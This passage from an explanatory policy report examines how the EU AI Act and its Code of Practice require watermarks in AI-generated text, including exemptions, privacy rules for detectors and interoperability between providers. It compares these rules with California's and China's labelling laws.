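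The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the EU market had until 2 December, and Jarovsky (2026) marked the end of that grace period in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 50(2) doesn't mention watermarks, but a recital to the Act lists them as one option alongside metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints. The specific demand for a watermark in text comes from the Code, published on 10 June 2026. The Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July and the EU's AI Board agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

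The Code is voluntary. Signing it makes it easier for a company to show that it obeys the law, but is not conclusive proof. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* warns companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers. The European Commission's list (2026) includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Amazon or xAI.

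In the Code, "will" marks measures that are mandatory for signatories, and "encouraged" and "may" mark optional ones. Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Free-form text is a bare sequence of characters, such as an answer in a chat window. It can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. A Word or PDF file must also carry digitally signed metadata. Anyone can check metadata in a standard format without sending the document to the provider, but the metadata is lost when someone pastes the text into an email.

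For text, the Code requires a marking method that changes the model's word choice. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest that logging, which stores copies of the output and leaves its wording alone, may suit text, but only as an optional supplement to marking. They mention its costs and its trade-offs with privacy and security. A signatory that keeps a log must limit it to the model's output and give users control over what it logs and for how long. It has no general duty to keep prompts.

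### Quality and the exemption for source code

The 200-token threshold is based on detection, since the Code defines a "very short text" as one that often can't carry a mark with even basic reliability. The drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. It depends only on length, not entropy. If every choice in a 200-token timetable is 99/1, the timetable has about 16 bits of entropy, as much as 16 tokens of prose with 50/50 choices. A slightly longer timetable would be subject to the rule even though a distribution-preserving watermark could hardly mark it.

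Source code is exempt at any length. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) define it as content in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute. The exemption covers database queries and JSON configuration files, and may also cover comments in ordinary language that form an integral part of the code.

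The Commission's Guidelines exempt code because it is meant for machines to read. Article 50(2) exists to help people recognise AI-generated content and so to reduce deception and manipulation. The Commission concludes that the article doesn't target content that is unrelated to this aim and that people can't perceive or aren't meant to interpret, verify or act on. The exemption therefore isn't evidence that regulators found watermarks harmful to code.

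The exemption still removes the legal duty to mark code, where the quality objection has the most experimental support. A provider that marks code by default can't cite Article 50(2) to justify doing so. But the exemption doesn't forbid marking code, and Anthropic includes Claude Code in its worldwide marking of supported output.

Much of an AI agent's work is out of scope for the same reason. The European Commission excludes intermediate reasoning, web requests and browser actions, as well as messages between machines that nobody reads. Most tool calls would fall under this exclusion, so a provider could leave them unmarked and avoid the errors that Lasso Security reported. The provider would need software to separate the calls from the surrounding prose.

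HTML is harder to classify because the Guidelines count markup languages as source code, but the Code gives text inside an HTML file as an example of text that needs both metadata and a watermark. If a model writes a news article as a web page, people will read the article and a browser will interpret the tags. Marking the article seems to fit the law's purpose, but neither document settles how to treat a page that mixes prose and markup.

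There is no equivalent exemption for other text that must be exact. Medical summaries, contracts and worked calculations are written for people to read and act on, so the reason for exempting code counts against exempting them. For such text, providers can rely only on the general allowance for technical feasibility and the limits of each type of content.

Strictly technical internal business documents, such as engineering designs or maintenance instructions, are exempt if they are meant only for a limited group of professionals inside the organisations that provide and use the system, and if there are safeguards against their leaving the company. The European Commission considers marking them disproportionate because it would do little for public trust. The engineer's report on the faulty product might qualify if she wrote it with a closed system that her employer runs for this purpose,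 but not if she used an ordinary consumer chatbot, because the exemption excludes public and consumer-facing systems.

None of the Code's four standards for a marking method covers the quality of the marked text. The standards are effectiveness (people can get and understand a detector's result), reliability (the result is accurate), robustness (the mark survives editing) and interoperability (different companies' systems work together). Signatories must test how detection accuracy varies with a text's length and meaning, but they don't have to compare a model's pass rate or factual accuracy with and without the watermark. The watermark must be imperceptible to people, but this doesn't rule out errors, because readers can also miss a wrong dose in a fluent summary.

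The robustness standard may push providers towards stronger marks. Bontcheva and colleagues list synonym substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation among the ordinary changes that a mark should survive where feasible. OpenAI's tests suggest that its watermark does little harm to quality, but the mark mostly disappears when synonyms replace a quarter of the words. A provider that wanted a more robust mark could switch to a distorting mode. Under the Code, signatories should strike the best balance among its four standards, which don't include text quality.

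### Proofreading, translation and summaries

Article 50(2) also exempts assistive functions for standard editing and systems that don't substantially alter the user's input. In the final Guidelines, the European Commission places grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and AI-generated translations in this group. Summaries need a mark, and so does rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning of a text.

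Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes that Claude's watermark covers proofreading and translation anyway. She explains that a watermark applied at the model level can't distinguish between writing a full draft and correcting a comma. Anthropic therefore describes a positive result as a sign that Claude may have processed a text, which is a weaker claim than saying Claude wrote it.

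However, a lightly corrected text should rarely test positive. A model that proofreads an essay mostly copies it, and each copied token is close to certain. If an essay has 1,000 tokens and the model has a 50/50 choice at 30 of them, the signal is about 0.7 standard deviations by the calculation for code under Christ and colleagues' scheme, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

Translation leaves far more freedom in word choice, so a student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English could well hand in a text with a detectable watermark, even though European law didn't require one. Her university would see only the positive result, and she would have to show that the ideas and the original were hers.

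### What a provider may do with a submitted text

European regulators addressed the privacy of detection much more directly. If the engineer's manager uploads her report to a signatory's detector, the Code requires the company to treat the report as privacy-sensitive and protect it in transit and in storage. The company may process it only to look for marks. It may collect only the personal data needed for the check, and it must delete the text immediately afterwards and keep no verbatim copy.

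Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code, so these commitments cover a point that Anthropic's announcement and support article leave open, at least for detection under the Code. Searching conversation logs to find out who had used the chatbot would normally break the rule limiting the purposes for which data may be used. The manager can't verify compliance himself, but a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can demand documents and access to the detector. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to that authority.

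The limits on purpose and data collection have exceptions. With a valid legal basis, a signatory may process the text or the user's data as far as necessary to maintain security, prevent abuse, or keep the detector working. It may also do so for feedback that users opt into and for improvements that follow their preferences.

"Abuse" probably means abuse of the detector, such as sending it thousands of slightly altered texts to learn how to remove the mark. But the Code doesn't define the word, and a provider might extend it to misuse of its chatbot. If a researcher submitted posts from a covert propaganda campaign, the provider would have an obvious motive to search its logs for the account that produced them.

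For security, signatories may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited period, so a record of the request can remain after the text is deleted. The journalist's leaked document would be gone from the provider's servers, but a log entry might still show that her newspaper had run a check that afternoon.

If a provider uses optional logging to help recognise its output, searching the log is part of detection, so the purpose rule doesn't prohibit it. The Code instead protects people by limiting the log to output data and requiring the provider to respect the confidentiality of journalists' sources. Such a log should be able to confirm that a model wrote a passage without showing who asked for it. The chat history that a provider keeps for its users is a separate record, and it does identify the account.

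According to the European Commission, marking focuses on how content came into being, "not on who created the content", and its Guidelines advise providers not to process information about the creator for marking or detection. A default watermark that carries a customer number would conflict with that advice. But the Guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

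Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage signatories to use privacy-preserving technology where feasible and to require only a "derivative" that doesn't reveal the content's meaning, rather than the text itself. The blinded numbers in VOW would fit this description. Because this is only encouraged, a signatory can still ask for the full text without breaking the Code.

Partial redaction has somewhat firmer support. Detection must still work after local changes to the content, and the Code gives the example of a user who blurs faces for privacy before submitting a picture. A manager who blacks out the names in a report is doing much the same thing.

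### Where the detector runs and who may use it

A signatory can offer its detector in one or more of three forms:

- a public specification, from which anyone can build a detector
- a piece of software that people run themselves
- a cloud service that people reach over the internet

With local software or a detector built from a specification, the manager could check the report without sending it off his computer. A cloud service would normally need the text.

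The European Commission prefers standard detectors that run locally and on networks cut off from the internet. Because no such standard exists for watermarks yet, it lets providers use their own detectors temporarily, until a standard detector emerges that is secure, preserves privacy and runs locally. This condition is hard to meet because local software for the watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use would contain the secret key, which a forger could extract. Under the Code, signatories should also protect access where open use could compromise the watermark. The Commission's long-term aim therefore depends on a different kind of watermark or on much better protection for keys.

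As a rule, a detector must be open to the general public if the public may come across the content. It must also be free, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who use a costly service very heavily.

Detectors for watermarks in free-form text are an exception. Signatories may restrict them to verified experts with a legitimate need, to the extent that the method is less reliable and could give misleading results. The restriction must end once better methods become the state of the art. Bontcheva and colleagues base the restriction on the risk of error, whereas Aaronson and OpenAI's Li have worried more that people would use a detector to remove the watermark.

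The restriction means that fewer confidential texts reach providers, since an ordinary employer doesn't have an expert's right of access. But it also prevents the engineer from checking a result that someone else uses against her.

When a user asks for proof of a detection result, a signatory must supply the result in a digitally signed file with the time and a hash of the submitted text. If a university accused a student based on such a file, she could hash her essay and see whether the university had tested the same version. The signature would show what the provider reported, but not that the provider had run the test correctly.

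According to the Guidelines, a provider that marks text without a means of detecting the mark does not meet Article 50(2). Anthropic began marking on 2 August, and Stan noted eleven days later that it had released no detector. By December it had a detector in private preview. When the grace period ended, Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

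### One text, several providers

A person checking an unfamiliar text doesn't know whose detector to use. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Signatories can adopt a shared access standard that passes a request to the relevant detectors, or put a public signpost in the content indicating which detector to use. They can also build a joint detector or find another solution that works comparably well.

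The shared standard could make the privacy problem worse. Suppose an employer checks 1,000 reports, of which 50 carry a mark, and the system sends every report to five providers. The providers receive 5,000 copies, and at most 50 of these go to a company whose model helped write the text. Using more providers also produces more false positives. If each detector has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, at least one detector would flag about 4.9% of the unmarked reports, or 47 of the 950, compared with nine or ten for a single provider.

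With a signpost, the employer's software could read the provider's name first and send each marked report only to that company. Under the Code, signatories that use the shared standard should avoid unnecessary traffic where software can read a signpost. The Code's glossary describes this as a way to streamline detection, but it would also protect privacy.

The benefit depends on what the software does when it finds no signpost. If it treats the text as unmarked and stops, the 950 unmarked reports are never sent to a provider, but if it then sends the text to every provider, all 950 are shared. Stopping is more private but makes evasion easier, because a cheat would only have to remove the signpost. The Code allows for detection tools that support signposts without requiring them, so either rule is possible.

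Signposts are also difficult to put into plain text. They could be invisible characters, which are easy to delete, or a second pattern in word choice. A second pattern would compete with the main watermark for the same limited entropy, and a text of 200 tokens has little of it. The Code requires that a signpost not weaken other watermarks, but doesn't explain how to do this in text.

A public signpost would also disclose information about the user, because anyone could tell from the engineer's emails that a particular company's chatbot had helped with them, even if access to the full detector remained restricted.

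A joint detector would avoid both the signpost and the five copies, because one operator would receive each text and test it for every participating company's mark. An operator independent of the providers would have no conversation logs to compare the text with. But it would hold or have access to all the keys, so a single break-in could compromise every participant's watermark.

### California and China

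California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers to offer a free detection tool for images, video and audio. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the Act's start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50(2). According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the definition of a provider includes companies with text generators, but the duties don't extend to text.

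A California State Senate analysis of the 2024 bill describes an earlier version in which the detection tool also covered text. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the European working group on marking, who called their rules "aligned" with California's, but the two sets of rules clearly differ on text.

The European and Californian rules both limit what detector providers may keep. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) bars a provider from collecting or keeping personal information from people who use its detector, except contact details from those who send feedback and agree to be contacted. The provider also may not keep submitted content longer than it needs to comply with the Act. Europe's requirement to delete text immediately is stricter than this, but California protects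 users' personal information more strictly, with no stated exception for preventing abuse. The Act does not cover text detectors, however, so neither of California's protections applies to people who check a text.

California's marks also carry more information. TechInformed reports that, as the Act stood in August, the hidden mark in an image had to include the provider, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. The detector had to withhold data that could be linked to a person, but a provider could still trace an image to an account if it kept a record of which account had received each identifier.

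Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that California's Senate Bill 1000 took effect on 30 September, extending the Act to providers with fewer than a million users and rewriting its rules on detection. While the bill was pending, Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) described a new "disclosure verification tool" with stronger privacy limits. None of the changes TechInformed listed in August would have extended the Act to cover text.

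China's labeling rules cover text but don't require a statistical watermark in it. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September that year. Services such as chatbots have to add a visible notice to generated text, for example at the beginning or end. Generated files must also carry a hidden label in their metadata with the provider's name or code and a number identifying the content. The Measures encourage but don't require digital watermarks.

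Metadata or a notice at the end of a program or medical summary doesn't affect which words the model chooses, so these labels avoid the objection that watermarking lowers the quality of the text. But they are easy to lose, since someone who copies a paragraph out of a file leaves the metadata behind.

The content number creates a privacy risk of the kind that the European Commission's Guidelines are meant to avoid. It doesn't name the user, but a provider that keeps the right records can match it to an account, and Chinese rules on synthetic content already require providers to verify their users' real identities. Users may ask for text without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then log who received the text and keep that log for at least six months.
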